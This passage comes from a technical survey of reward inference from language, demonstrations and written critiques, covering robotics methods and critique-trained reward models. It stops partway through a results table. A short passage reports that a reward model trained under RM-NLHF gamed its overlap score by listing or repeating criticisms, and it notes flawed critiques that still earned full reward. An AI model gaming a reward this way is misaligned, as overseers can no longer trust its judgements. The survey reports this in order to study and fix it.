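To see what a mistake costs, suppose that a shortcut over the grass earns the robot 3 points if grass is allowed and loses it 1 if not, while the pavement earns nothing. At odds of one in three the shortcut is worth taking, so the literal robot takes it whatever it has seen. The pedagogic robot takes it only after seeing someone on the grass. Their average scores are:

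| | The person is teaching | The person is not teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic robot | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| Literal robot | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Milli and Dragan prove that these four pairs can never fall in a different order, though they may tie, in any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff. The proof takes three steps:

1. The pedagogic robot is the best possible partner for a teacher, so with a teacher it does at least as well as the literal robot.
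2. A teacher adapts her behaviour to the literal robot, so she does at least as well with it as a literal person does.
3. The literal robot is the best possible partner for a literal person, so with her it does at least as well as the pedagogic robot.

A literal robot facing a teacher therefore never does worse than a pedagogic robot facing someone who isn't teaching, and Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal assumption is safer. But this is a claim about the worst case and doesn't settle which robot to build. In the example, a robot loses half a point by wrongly assuming that a person isn't teaching, and a quarter of a point by wrongly assuming that they are. The pedagogic robot therefore scores higher on average if more than a third of people teach.

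Milli and Dragan's data make a stronger case for the literal robot. They reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people crossed a grid with three colours of tile, each either safe or dangerous. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others knew that a learner would watch, and also earned the learner's points. The robots had to infer which colours were safe. The pedagogic robot did clearly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with teachers. Even with teachers, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal robot, though the difference was not significant.

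In simulations where people followed the teaching model exactly, the pedagogic robot was more accurate than the literal robot. Real teachers followed the model less closely, and the literal model described 30% of them better. Simulating such a mixture lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90% and hardly changed the literal robot's. The pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate at 90%, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify.

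A model that predicted people's behaviour more accurately did not help either. Milli and Dragan use a small numerical example to show that better prediction can even make inference worse. In a kitchen version of their example, owners who care about speed make three remarks, "that was quick" twice and "nice job" once. Owners who care about quiet make six, "that was quiet" four times and "nice job" twice. Model A has these frequencies exactly right. Model B wrongly predicts that owners who care about quiet say "nice job" two-thirds of the time. Model A assigns the nine remarks four times the probability that model B does. But if a robot starts at even odds and hears "nice job", it stays at even odds with model A. With model B it moves to a two-thirds probability that the owner cares about quiet, which is correct because two of the three "nice job" remarks came from such owners.

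Model B does better because its error offsets an error in the prior. The prior gave even odds, but six of the nine remarks come from people who care about quiet. Correcting the prior would make model A the better choice again. A developer who improves the speaker model but keeps a wrong prior may therefore make the inferred rewards worse.

Sumers and colleagues cite Milli and Dragan's warning and propose inferring the speaker's horizon to reduce the risk. The mushroom results partly support them. Every pragmatic listener beat the literal one overall, including those with a wrong fixed horizon. But the literal listener is easy to beat on instructions, because it learns nothing about the weights from them. Descriptions give information about the weights even when taken at face value, and the literal listener won on those, much as Milli and Dragan's work with robots would suggest. Inferring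 the speaker's type helps only with the types the designer thought of. The listener that inferred the horizon allowed for guides who thought one pick ahead or ten, but not for guides who disliked saying false things.

### How much a small error can cost

No speaker model will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct one gives nearly correct rewards. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), wrong assumptions about people's irrationality made reward inference worse than the irrationality itself did. For example, one short-sighted simulated person walks to a nearby reward because she can't see a better one further off. A robot that assumes she plans far ahead wrongly concludes that the distant reward is not much better to her.

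Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this mathematically, also for behaviour. Their first result is discouraging, because it shows that a small error in the model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose the kitchen robot's speaker model predicts that owners who care about speed say "that'll do" once in 1,000 remarks, and owners who care about quiet say it once in 10,000. In fact the second group says it once in 100. The model is still right for about 99% of that group's remarks. But when the robot hears "that'll do", it puts the odds at ten to one that the owner cares about speed, when they should be ten to one for quiet.

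Hong and colleagues prove a general version for tasks with a continuous range of actions. For any model of the person and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount and for whom the observed actions are the most likely ones. Yet the weights inferred for this person have a squared error more than half the largest possible. The proof makes this person unusually likely to take exactly the actions the robot observed. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, and an owner who says "that'll do" once in 100 remarks will seldom mislead anyone.

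Their second result is a guarantee for the average case:

expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model

The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the person's real ones, averaged over the situations she gets into. Halving it halves the bound on the error. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this requires that once a rising reward has made an action less attractive, raising that reward further doesn't make the action attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better.

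Speech may well break this condition, although Hong and colleagues did not test this. A polite owner might praise an excellent job, say nothing about a mediocre one and praise a terrible one to be kind. The divergence is also infinite, and the bound useless, if the person does something to which the model assigns zero probability. With a speaker model limited to a fixed list of sentences, this happens whenever a person says something that isn't on the list.

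Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, underestimated the chance of accidents or were still learning to steer a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander. They also trained a model to imitate ten real players. In every case, the inferred reward improved as the assumed model of the person got closer to the person's behaviour. This is encouraging, but the robot only had to infer one number each time, such as the position of the landing pad. Hong and colleagues also assumed that unlimited ambiguity of the speed-or-quiet kind does not arise.

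Assumptions about how a person chooses also limit what can be inferred from her choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers people who are still discovering their own tastes. If the robot assumes only that a person's average loss, compared with always choosing the best option, keeps shrinking, it can learn which option she likes best, but no method can guarantee learning how much she likes the others. If her choices stay noisy while her estimates of her own tastes settle on the truth, the robot can learn that too. Her mistakes are informative because she makes small ones more often than large ones.

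### Guarantees for learning from language

All of these methods require knowing how preferences turn into words or actions. Xu and colleagues, in work that first appeared as *Provably Learning from Language Feedback*, prove a guarantee without that knowledge. They assume that the feedback is unbiased, that the learner has a way to check hypotheses against it (a "verifier"), and that the learner knows what each hypothesis implies about rewards. For example, given the hypothesis "this user enjoys fantasy films from this century", the learner can score any film.

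Their algorithm, HELiX, keeps every hypothesis that still fits the feedback well enough. If some action is best under all of them, it takes that action. Otherwise it finds the hypothesis that promises the highest reward, acts on it and learns from the response. Xu and colleagues prove that the total regret after T rounds grows no faster than about

T^(3/4) × (log N)^(1/4) × √d

Here N is the number of meaningfully different hypotheses, and d is the measure of difficulty from the example of the hidden solution. The average loss per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but slowly, since halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds. If the verifier's penalty is a squared prediction error, halving it takes only four times as many.

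Without a speaker model, the verifier must instead detect when praise is only politeness. Xu and colleagues show that the guarantee can still hold when the verifier makes small errors, but misreading a lasting habit of speech is a larger error.

In practice, a language model has to supply and judge the hypotheses. Xu and colleagues' version collected more reward in Battleship and Minesweeper than the same model did with a single line of reasoning. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how reliably language models can produce varied hypotheses that fit the evidence.

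A newer method tests each interpretation before relying on it. In *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, Li, Jiang and Li (2026) treat what a user wants as a set of hard requirements, such as a comedy from the 1990s. When their system, TRACE, infers a requirement from a remark, it makes several suggestions that meet it and checks for objections. "I wanted something from the 90s" contradicts a guess of "1980s" and supplies a new guess. "I wanted a comedy" reveals a missing requirement without contradicting the decade. If each suggestion has a 30% chance of exposing a wrong guess, the error remains undetected 17% of the time after five suggestions and 0.5% of the time after 15.

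Li and colleagues prove that if TRACE can only detect contradictions, the number of guesses it must test grows with the number of possible requirements. If users' remarks also name what is missing, the number of guesses grows only with the number of actual requirements divided by the chance of extracting one from an informative remark. The second result assumes that TRACE never extracts a false requirement and that any false requirement would rule out all the best options.

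In a film recommendation task, they also tested the effect of misreading people by replacing half of the requirements the system extracted with wrong ones. TRACE still succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 8% for the best method that accepted each requirement immediately. Without the deliberate errors, the figures were 90% and 23%.

This robustness depends on recognising objections. When Li and colleagues replaced their rule-based detector with a language model, the version of TRACE that relies only on contradictions found an acceptable list in 21% of runs, down from 57%. Their users also objected plainly. A user who politely thanked the system for every suggestion would never expose a wrong guess, however many times it was tested.

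## Robots that combine vague requests with demonstrations and corrections

A polite user may never expose TRACE's wrong guesses, but a robot working next to someone can also learn from her movements. She can guide its arm along the path she wants, or push it away from something. Several recent methods are based on the claim that her words and movements resolve each other's ambiguity. In Jeon and colleagues' scheme, the robot would multiply the probabilities of her words and her movements, which assumes that the two are independent given her preferences.

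### From a request to reward settings

Most of the systems described so far needed hand-made word lists or thousands of labelled examples before they could interpret anything. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, gave the job to a general-purpose language model, GPT-4. It first fills in a template that describes the requested movement in English. It then turns the description into code that sets the numbers in a ready-made reward function:

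R = −Σ wᵢ × n(rᵢ)

Each rᵢ measures how far the robot is from a target, such as a certain body height, and n turns that difference into a penalty. GPT-4 sets the targets and the weights wᵢ. A motion planner then repeatedly searches for the movements that score best.

The system was told that it was late in the afternoon and that the robot should head towards the sunset. It had to work out that this meant west, which no list of direction words would have covered. Across 17 tasks on a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated robot hand, the method solved 90%, compared with 50% when the language model had to choose from a fixed set of skills. Without the English description, GPT-4 often rewarded opening the drawer but did not reward moving the hand to the handle, a step that a person would also leave out of the request.

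Someone still had to write the templates and the list of reward terms. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a request such as "walk gracefully" is hard to put into words. Their system also uses only one interpretation of each request and doesn't estimate how likely the others are.

Later work automates more of the manual work. In *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026), a language model splits a task description into stages with a reward for each, and a vision-language model checks camera images to see which stage the robot has reached. Because the vision-language model makes mistakes, the system keeps a probability for every stage.

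### What a demonstration leaves open

A robot arm is carrying a mug of coffee across a table. Its user guides it along a path close to her and well away from her laptop, and says "Stay away." The path could mean that she wants the mug near her or away from the laptop, and she doesn't say what the arm should stay away from. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) start from this kind of case in *Masked IRL*.

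Some invented probabilities show how the two can help each other. Suppose there are three possible preferences, all equally likely at first.

| What she might want | Probability of this path | Probability of "Stay away" | Result of combining both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug away from the laptop | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Mug close to her | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Mug away from the table | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.11 |

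Either source alone would leave the robot split almost evenly between two answers. Combining them leaves one clear favourite, because each source rules out an answer that the other can't rule out.

Masked IRL does not calculate these probabilities. It asks language models to do the reasoning and uses their answers to train a reward function from demonstrations, in three steps:

1. GPT-5 reads the instruction, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points. It then rewrites the instruction so that it explains why the two paths differ. "Stay away" might become "Stay away from the laptop". If the paths fit two explanations, it returns both.
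2. GPT-4o reads the rewritten instruction and a list of the 19 numbers that describe the scene, such as the position of the laptop and the tilt of the robot's hand. It marks each number j as relevant (mⱼ = 1) or irrelevant (mⱼ = 0).
3. A neural network learns the reward function R from the demonstrations and instructions, with an added penalty for paying attention to anything marked irrelevant.

The penalty works by changing one number at a time and checking whether the reward moves:

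penalty = Σ (1 − mⱼ) × |R(scene with number j changed) − R(scene)|

Two reward functions can fit the demonstration equally well, one giving points for distance from the laptop and the other for closeness to the user. If GPT-4o has marked the user's position as irrelevant, training shifts it at random, say by 0.3 directly away from the mug. This leaves the first reward unchanged but lowers the second by 0.3. Hwang and colleagues multiplied the penalty for such changes by 10 in simulation, so the second function adds 3 to the loss that training tries to reduce, and training favours the first.

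If GPT-4o wrongly labels a number irrelevant, enough demonstrations can outweigh the resulting penalty. Deleting the irrelevant numbers would be simpler, but a single mistake would then permanently remove important information from the reward function's input.

Hwang and colleagues tested this on simulated people with preferences about five features: distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the angle of the mug. Each simulated person liked, disliked or ignored each feature, which gives 242 combinations, excluding the one in which everything is ignored. They measured how often the learned reward function ranked two new paths in the right order. The main baseline used Fu and colleagues' approach, in which the network is given the command but no marks showing which numbers are relevant. On average, it needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match the performance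 of Hwang and colleagues' method. Deleting the irrelevant numbers worked well when the marks were perfect and poorly when GPT-4o supplied them.

The vague instructions expressed six simple preferences, such as staying close to the table, but left out either the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table"). GPT-5 recovered the full instruction 76.4% of the time. A random guess would be right about 42% of the time, since there were three possibilities for a missing object and two for a missing relation. The table shows how well GPT-4o then marked the relevant numbers.

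| Instruction | Share of marked numbers that were relevant | Share of relevant numbers that it marked |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Vague, then clarified | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Clear from the start | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Clarification kept GPT-4o from marking many irrelevant numbers as relevant, but did not help it find relevant numbers it had missed. The misses matter more, because wrongly leaving out the laptop makes the penalty push training away from the correct reward function, while wrongly including the user's position only deprives it of a hint.

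Masked IRL with clarified instructions ranked new paths correctly 21.4% more often than the baseline with vague instructions. This figure is somewhat inflated, because Hwang and colleagues ran the clarification five times and trained on the most accurate run. On a real arm, the paths chosen with the learned reward fell short of the best available path by 44.8% less than the baseline's. Two experts gave all 1,200 demonstrations for the real arm, following assigned preferences, and neither test involved people expressing preferences of their own.

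### A push and a remark in one update

Masked IRL learns from a batch of demonstrations collected beforehand, while QuickLAP, by Abi Nader and colleagues, learns as the robot works. In its main example, a car heads towards some traffic cones, and the driver turns the wheel and says "Stay away from the cones!" The turn alone is ambiguous because it changes several features at once. The car ends up further from the cones, but also off the centre of its lane and perhaps closer to a puddle.

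QuickLAP updates the weight of each feature separately:

new wᵢ = wᵢ + (σᵢ² × ΔΦᵢ + μᵢ) / (Λᵢ × σᵢ² + 1)

ΔΦᵢ is how much the correction raised feature i. A language model reads the remark and outputs whether it concerns the feature, how far to shift the feature's weight (μᵢ), and a confidence score for that shift (m, from 0 to 1). The variance σᵢ² is roughly ((1 − m)/m)², so it grows quickly as confidence falls. Λᵢ controls how firmly the weight stays at its current value, and is about 1 for a feature the remark concerns and a million for any other.

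Suppose the correction raises the cone-distance feature by 0.4, and the language model proposes raising its weight by 2.

| Confidence in the remark | Multiplier on the correction (0.4) | Multiplier on the proposed shift (2) | Change in the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 ("Be careful") | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| 0.9 ("Steer clear of the cone") | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.98 |

With QuickLAP, the car learns mostly from the driver's steering correction when the accompanying remark is vague, and mostly from the remark when it is clear. Suppose the correction lowered the lane-keeping feature by 0.3. A system that used only the correction would lower that feature's weight by 0.3, but QuickLAP would change it by less than a millionth, because the driver wasn't talking about lanes.

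The number 2 is the weak point, because "Steer clear of the cone" contains no quantity and the language model has to make one up. At high confidence, that number accounts for almost the whole change. QuickLAP caps it at five times the change in the feature. Abi Nader and colleagues also assume that the proposed shifts are right on average and that the stated confidence is meaningful, but they acknowledge that calibrating language models this way remains an open problem.

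A test of the method in a driving simulator used six remarks of varying vagueness. The figures below are the errors in the learned weights after four corrections, averaged over the remarks.

| Scenario | Corrections only | QuickLAP | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, cone | 0.69 | 0.21 | 70% |
| Two lanes, cone and puddle | 0.59 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Three lanes, cone, puddle and car | 0.45 | 0.35 | 23% |
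| Four lanes, several of each | 0.32 | 0.21 | 35% |

The paper's headline reduction of over 70% therefore applies only to the two simplest scenarios. As expected, the vaguer request helped less. Averaged over the scenarios, the error was 0.28 after "Be careful" and 0.17 after "Steer clear of the cone", compared with 0.51 for corrections alone. "Be careful" helped as much as it did because the language model also received a list of how the correction had changed each feature. Without that list, the model could not identify what the driver should be careful about, and the error rose sharply.

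A version that left the correction out of the update formula, but still showed it to the language model, did just as well in simulation, which suggests that the formula itself added little there. The formula mattered more in a study with real people, in which fifteen non-experts watched the intended behaviour and then taught it to the simulated car with a steering wheel and spoken remarks. QuickLAP's error was significantly lower than with both the language-only version and corrections alone. Participants also preferred QuickLAP to both, and rated it more understandable and collaborative than corrections alone, though not significantly easier to use or more predictable.

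Abi Nader and colleagues attribute the difference from the simulations to how people talk. Participants said things like "move to the right lane", which corresponds to none of the car's features, so the system relied more on the steering. One participant mistakenly steered towards an obstacle while saying "stay away", and the remark kept the system from fully learning the error. In an earlier pilot with 12 experts and a simulated robot arm, the language-only version had done about as well as the full one, but the experts' remarks were presumably closer to the kind the system was built to handle.

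### Asking about what was badly taught

Both methods interpret whatever the person provides. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method for finding what is missing from that input and having the robot ask about it.

Someone who is concentrating on keeping a mug upright may guide it past a laptop at a different distance each time. Either she doesn't care about the laptop, or she cares but wasn't paying attention to it. Merker and colleagues express this by giving each feature its own attention level βᵢ in the usual noisy-choice formula:

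P(path | w) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ × wᵢ × Φᵢ)

Only the product of the attention level βᵢ and the weight wᵢ affects the path. A weight of 4 with an attention level of 0.25 predicts the same demonstrations as a weight of 1 with full attention. If her attention is zero, every weight predicts the same demonstrations, so more demonstrations won't help identify the weight.

The robot can at least find out which features are in doubt. If the demonstrator was controlling a feature, its value should be similar in every demonstration. The method measures how much each feature varies and compares this with the variation in simulated demonstrations where the feature was either controlled or ignored. It then picks the set of neglected features that best explains the pattern. Since irrelevant features vary too, a language model first removes any that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task.

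The robot's question follows a template that states "I am uncertain how to handle [feature]" and then requests another demonstration focused on that feature. When learning from the new demonstrations, the robot assumes the person gave high attention to the named feature and low attention to the rest. It assumes the opposite for the original demonstrations.

In simulation, a robot arm received ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, followed by up to five more. Asking about the features the method had identified generally led to better rewards than asking about random ones. The gain was small when the neglected feature was height above the table, because paths that did well on the other features tended to do well on height too.

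Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to teach a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot either gave no guidance, showed the path it would currently take, or named the feature it was unsure about. On a scale from 0 to 1, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but got worse by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 when the robot showed its path.

These differences are statistically significant but small, and most of the benefit didn't come from better demonstrations. When the robot treated all demonstrations alike, naming the feature also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When it assumed in every condition that people had focused on the neglected feature, the differences between the conditions were no longer significant. The question helped mainly because the robot then knew what the answer was about. In the other two conditions it would have had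 to guess, and people who had only seen the robot's path often misidentified the problem.

Contrary to two other predictions, naming the feature didn't reduce the workload people reported, and as many people preferred seeing the path as hearing the question (five of 12 each). The robot always named the right feature in this study, so the results don't show how people would respond to a mistaken question.

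The question was also ambiguous. When told that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some participants demonstrated a comfortable working distance, while others moved the mug as far away as they could. In the laptop task, distances varied more after the question than in either of the other conditions, even though the researchers had told everyone beforehand that the robot should stay away from electronics. Merker and colleagues suggest showing a picture alongside the question.

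### When a second source does not help

The calculation with the mug worked because the two sources were ambiguous in different ways. If each source is equally likely under two preferences, combining them doesn't help the robot tell the preferences apart, and it is left with its initial beliefs about them. For example, an owner who thinks it rude to complain about noise won't mention it, and if she guides the arm by hand with its motors idle, her demonstration can't show that noise bothers her either. A robot that looked for neglected features could ask her about noise, but only if noise was on its list of features.

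*Masked IRL* can make such an omission worse because it takes what a person talks about as a guide to what she cares about. Suppose a user always holds the mug low over the table because she worries about it falling, but says only "Stay away from the laptop." If GPT-4o treats the instruction as complete, it marks the table's height as irrelevant, and the penalty trains the reward function to ignore height even though her demonstrations contain evidence about it. QuickLAP also relies on what the person mentions, but more cautiously. It leaves the weight of an unmentioned feature almost unchanged, so it learns almost nothing from a correction that the driver doesn't explain.

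More evidence of the same kind may not help either. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) placed a cup beside a laptop and tried to teach a simulated robot to avoid only the laptop. Moving the robot away from one object also moved it away from the other, so such corrections couldn't identify the laptop as the problem, however many were given. Moving the laptop did identify it, because the cup stayed in place. Even then, only one of the four models they tested learned roughly the right area to avoid.

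A robot also needs to detect when it lacks the evidence to judge. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models that score robot behaviour from video, and none signalled when the camera angle needed to judge the behaviour was missing. The person's remark may also be wrong. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) describes a system that treats a user's factual correction as a hypothesis until the robot's observations confirm or contradict it.

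The remark and the movement may not be independent evidence, because in both *Masked IRL* and QuickLAP a language model interprets the remark in light of the movement. A mistake about one can therefore carry over to the other. The model's interpretation also reflects its assumptions about what people usually want. Suppose a user says "careful" to a robot carrying coffee, and the language model gives a 0.95 probability that this refers to the laptop and 0.05 that it refers to the old letters beside it. If the user then demonstrates a path that is three times as likely from someone worried about the letters as from someone worried about the laptop, the probability for the laptop only falls to 0.86. It would take three such demonstrations to make the letters more likely, and only if the language model didn't interpret each one as another attempt to protect the laptop.

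*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system that uses a language model's common sense to edit a robot's list of features. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", it can add the laptop, broaden this to all electronics and drop a nearby bowl from the list. In a study with 12 people, participants rated FLEX as better at understanding their intent than one method that could only add features and another that could only remove them. But the researchers had assigned the preferences, and nearly everyone shares them, such as keeping coffee away from electronics and a lit candle away from tissues. The researchers acknowledge that the language model's common sense fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. For example, someone who uses an old phone as a coaster would have to correct the robot if it kept coffee away from the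 phone.

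## Written critiques used to train language models

Much of the feedback that language models receive on their work is written. For example, a reader explains what is wrong with a summary, or why one answer is better than another. In 2023, Casper and colleagues wrote that nobody had applied reward inference from language to these models. Researchers were already training them on written critiques by then, but without inferring a reward.

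### Critiques as editing instructions

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, wrote comments on 100 machine-written summaries of Reddit posts. A version of GPT-3 then used each comment to rewrite the summary 20 times. A program picked the rewrite closest in meaning to the comment, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to produce such summaries directly. In 51% of comparisons, evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries to ones written by Reddit users. The rate was 44% for a model trained on the summaries before rewriting, but each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the difference could be chance.

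A year later, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, hired annotators to comment on 5,000 summaries. Each comment had to address the summary's most important shortcoming, in whatever words the annotator liked. With many writers, the program for picking a rewrite stopped working, and its choice beat a random rewrite only 48% of the time. Scheurer and colleagues think this is because their own comments had often described the ideal summary, while the annotators' comments were much more varied. They replaced the program with a language model that judged whether a rewrite had taken the comment into account, and its choices beat a random rewrite 56% of the time. (Picking the longest rewrite did even better, at 65%.)

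The model trained on the chosen rewrites produced summaries that beat the hired annotators' summaries 31% of the time, compared with 29% for a model trained on the annotators' summaries. The first figure rose to 51% when a reward model trained on ordinary comparisons picked the best of 64 summaries.

This method treats each comment as an instruction. A language model picks the rewrite based only on whether it follows the comment, so a mistaken or half-hearted comment has as much influence as a good one. The method doesn't estimate what the annotator values, and the model being trained learns about her preferences only from the edited examples.

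### Right choices for bad reasons

Some reward models have since begun to write critiques themselves. A generative reward model typically reads two answers, writes a critique of them and picks one as better. Developers train it by reinforcement learning on pairs of answers that people have already compared. It receives a reward of 1 for picking the answer people preferred and 0 for picking the other.

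Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that a model rewarded for picking the right one of two answers would earn the reward half the time by guessing. Bad reasoning can easily lead to the right choice between two answers, though it seldom leads to the right number in a maths problem. In one of their examples, both answers explain the causes of the French Revolution. The model's critique describes both as factually correct and favours the first for its better structure. The human critic also prefers the first, but because the second contains historical errors. The model still earns the full reward, so training makes such critiques more likely.

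Wang and colleagues measured how often models choose correctly between two answers but write a flawed critique. They used HelpSteer3, a dataset of answer pairs with human preferences and written comments. When the model chose correctly, its critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a specialised 7-billion-parameter reward model. A language model judged a critique flawed if it overlapped too little with the human's, so a critique that gave a sound reason the human didn't mention would also count as flawed.

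### Turning agreement into a reward

Their method, RM-NLHF, pays a bonus for giving the human's reasons. GPT-5 mini lists the key arguments in each critique, meaning reasons strong enough to decide the choice, and counts the ones in common. Two arguments match only if they make the same point about the same answer. Precision, P, is the share of the model's arguments that the human also made. Recall, R, is the share of the human's arguments that the model also made. The two combine into

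F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and the model gets the bonus if F1 is above 0.5. If the human identified a fatal error, such as a harmful statement, that error counts as her only argument.

| Human's arguments | Model's arguments | In common | F1 | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | No |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.80 | Yes |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | No |

The total reward is −1 for a badly formatted assessment, 0 for the wrong choice, and 1 + λ × bonus for the right choice, where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The model writes eight assessments of each pair, and training reinforces those that earn more than the average. If all eight choose correctly, the usual reward gives them all the same score, so the model learns nothing from the pair. If λ is 1 and two of the eight also give the human's reasons, those two earn 2 and the others earn 1. The average is 1.25, so training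 favours those two.

Wang and colleagues checked the overlap score against their own verdicts on 49 critiques. GPT-5 mini's score agreed with their verdicts on 42, or 86%. When GPT-5 mini judged the critiques without a human critique for comparison, it agreed on only 24. Having the human critique clearly helps, but with so few cases, the true accuracy with it could be anywhere from about 73% to 93%.

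The score was also easy to game. When the reward depended on recall alone, the model learned to list as many criticisms as it could. With F1 as the reward, long training led it to repeat the same criticism over and over, so GPT-5 mini is now instructed to give zero to any critique that repeats itself.

### Pairs that nobody has explained

Human critiques are expensive, and most preference data has none. Of the 164,062 pairs that Wang and colleagues used, only the 36,255 from HelpSteer3 came with human critiques. For the rest, they trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the question, both answers and the first model's critique. They trained MetaRM on the pairs with human critiques, minimising the squared difference between its prediction and the reward calculated from the human critique.

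As the reward model learns, its critiques change, and a MetaRM trained on the early ones becomes less accurate. The researchers therefore update MetaRM at every step on fresh critiques of HelpSteer3 pairs before using it on the other pairs. In a smaller experiment, they hid half of the human critiques. Updating MetaRM throughout gave an average score of 55.5% across seven benchmarks, compared with 54.9% when they froze it after its initial training. Without MetaRM, when only half of the pairs could earn the bonus, the score was 53.5%. The researchers report that this setup did worse than ignoring the critiques altogether.

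The table shows the main results for models built on the same 7-billion-parameter base. RM-R1 and RRM are earlier generative reward models trained only on whether they chose correctly.

| Reward model | Average over seven benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model without special training | 52.1 |
| RM-R1 | 57.6 |
| RRM | 58.9 |
| RM-NLHF's data, rewarded only for the right choice | 61.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 63.4 |

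The paper reports an average of 64.8% for RM-NLHF, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%. The critiques therefore account for about 1.9 points. Most of the lead over RM-R1 and RRM comes from other differences in training, such as the data.

The critiques changed more than the scores did. RM-NLHF's critiques of the HelpSteer3 test pairs contained 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the version rewarded only for its choices. RM-NLHF used words like "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. Wang and colleagues also trained one chat model with each version. Four other language models judged the answers, favoring the model trained with RM-NLHF 52% of the time and the other model 39% of the time, with the rest tied.

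### Learning which points matter

A single overlap score doesn't tell the reward model which argument it missed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, keep the individual points. They use 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 pairs with only a preferred answer. Qwen3.7-Max, a large language model, first turns each human critique into a rubric, a list of the points that a good critique of that pair should cover. Two smaller models then learn from its work:

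1. A rubric writer learns to produce such a list from the question and the two answers alone, so it can also write one for a pair that nobody has explained.
2. A verifier compares the reward model's critique with the rubric and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect.

With m points matched, u missing and e incorrect, the critique scores

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

and this score replaces RM-NLHF's all-or-nothing bonus. If a rubric has four points, a critique that matches two and leaves out two scores 0.67. If it misstates one of the two instead of leaving it out, it scores 0.57. Arguments that aren't in the rubric cost nothing, whereas in RM-NLHF they lower the precision.

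The rubric also helps when the reward model chooses wrongly in every assessment of a pair. The model then gets one of its critiques back with the rubric and the verifier's marks, but not the correct choice, and tries again. If it chooses correctly this time, the new attempt replaces the old one, so training has a correct attempt to reinforce.

The rubric writer keeps learning throughout. It receives a higher reward when its rubrics score critiques that led to the right choice above those that led to the wrong one. Where a human critique exists, the writer's rubrics should also rank the correct assessments in the same order as the rubric based on that critique.

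| Average over seven benchmarks (%) | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for the right choice | 65.93 | 67.44 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.25 | 67.21 |
| EnGRICH | 69.22 | 70.32 |

RM-NLHF hardly differs from the simplest method in this test. Its competitors ran the test, with less data and different base models, but this result and the corrected average above together suggest that an overlap score alone adds little accuracy.

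EnGRICH's gain is larger, but the human critiques don't explain all of it. When Li and colleagues froze the rubric writer after its initial training on human critiques, the Gemma model's average fell to 66.7%, below that of the model rewarded only for its choices. The gain therefore depended on the rubric writer's later training, in which four-fifths of the pairs had no human critique. Still, results improved as the researchers raised the number of human critiques from none to 12,000. Scoring the critiques also made the reasoning more reliable. When the researchers removed that score, GPT-5.5 judged the critique unreliable for 26% of correct choices, up from 17%.

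### Tying a comment to the words it concerns

In the object-collecting game, a learner who heard "good job" couldn't tell which object had earned the praise. A language model has the same trouble when it receives one number for an answer of several hundred words. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, a separate project from RM-NLHF, use the critique to locate the good and bad parts:

1. GPT-4o reads an answer, reasons about its quality, writes a critique, and lists the phrases in the answer that the critique supports calling good or poor.
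2. A smaller model learns to produce both the critique and the lists.
3. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a good phrase earns +1, every token in a poor phrase earns −1, and the rest earn 0.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the good phrases more likely and the poor ones less likely.

Earlier tokens receive part of the reward or penalty for a later phrase, because an early choice of words can cause a later mistake. With a typical decay factor of 0.95 per token, a token 20 places before a poor phrase receives about 36% of its penalty.

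The table compares this method with PPO, a standard algorithm that here uses one score for the whole answer, and with Scheurer and colleagues' method of training on rewrites. ROUGE-L measures how closely a summary's wording matches that of a human-written one.

| Method | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Programming tasks solved (%) | Open questions (AlpacaEval, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
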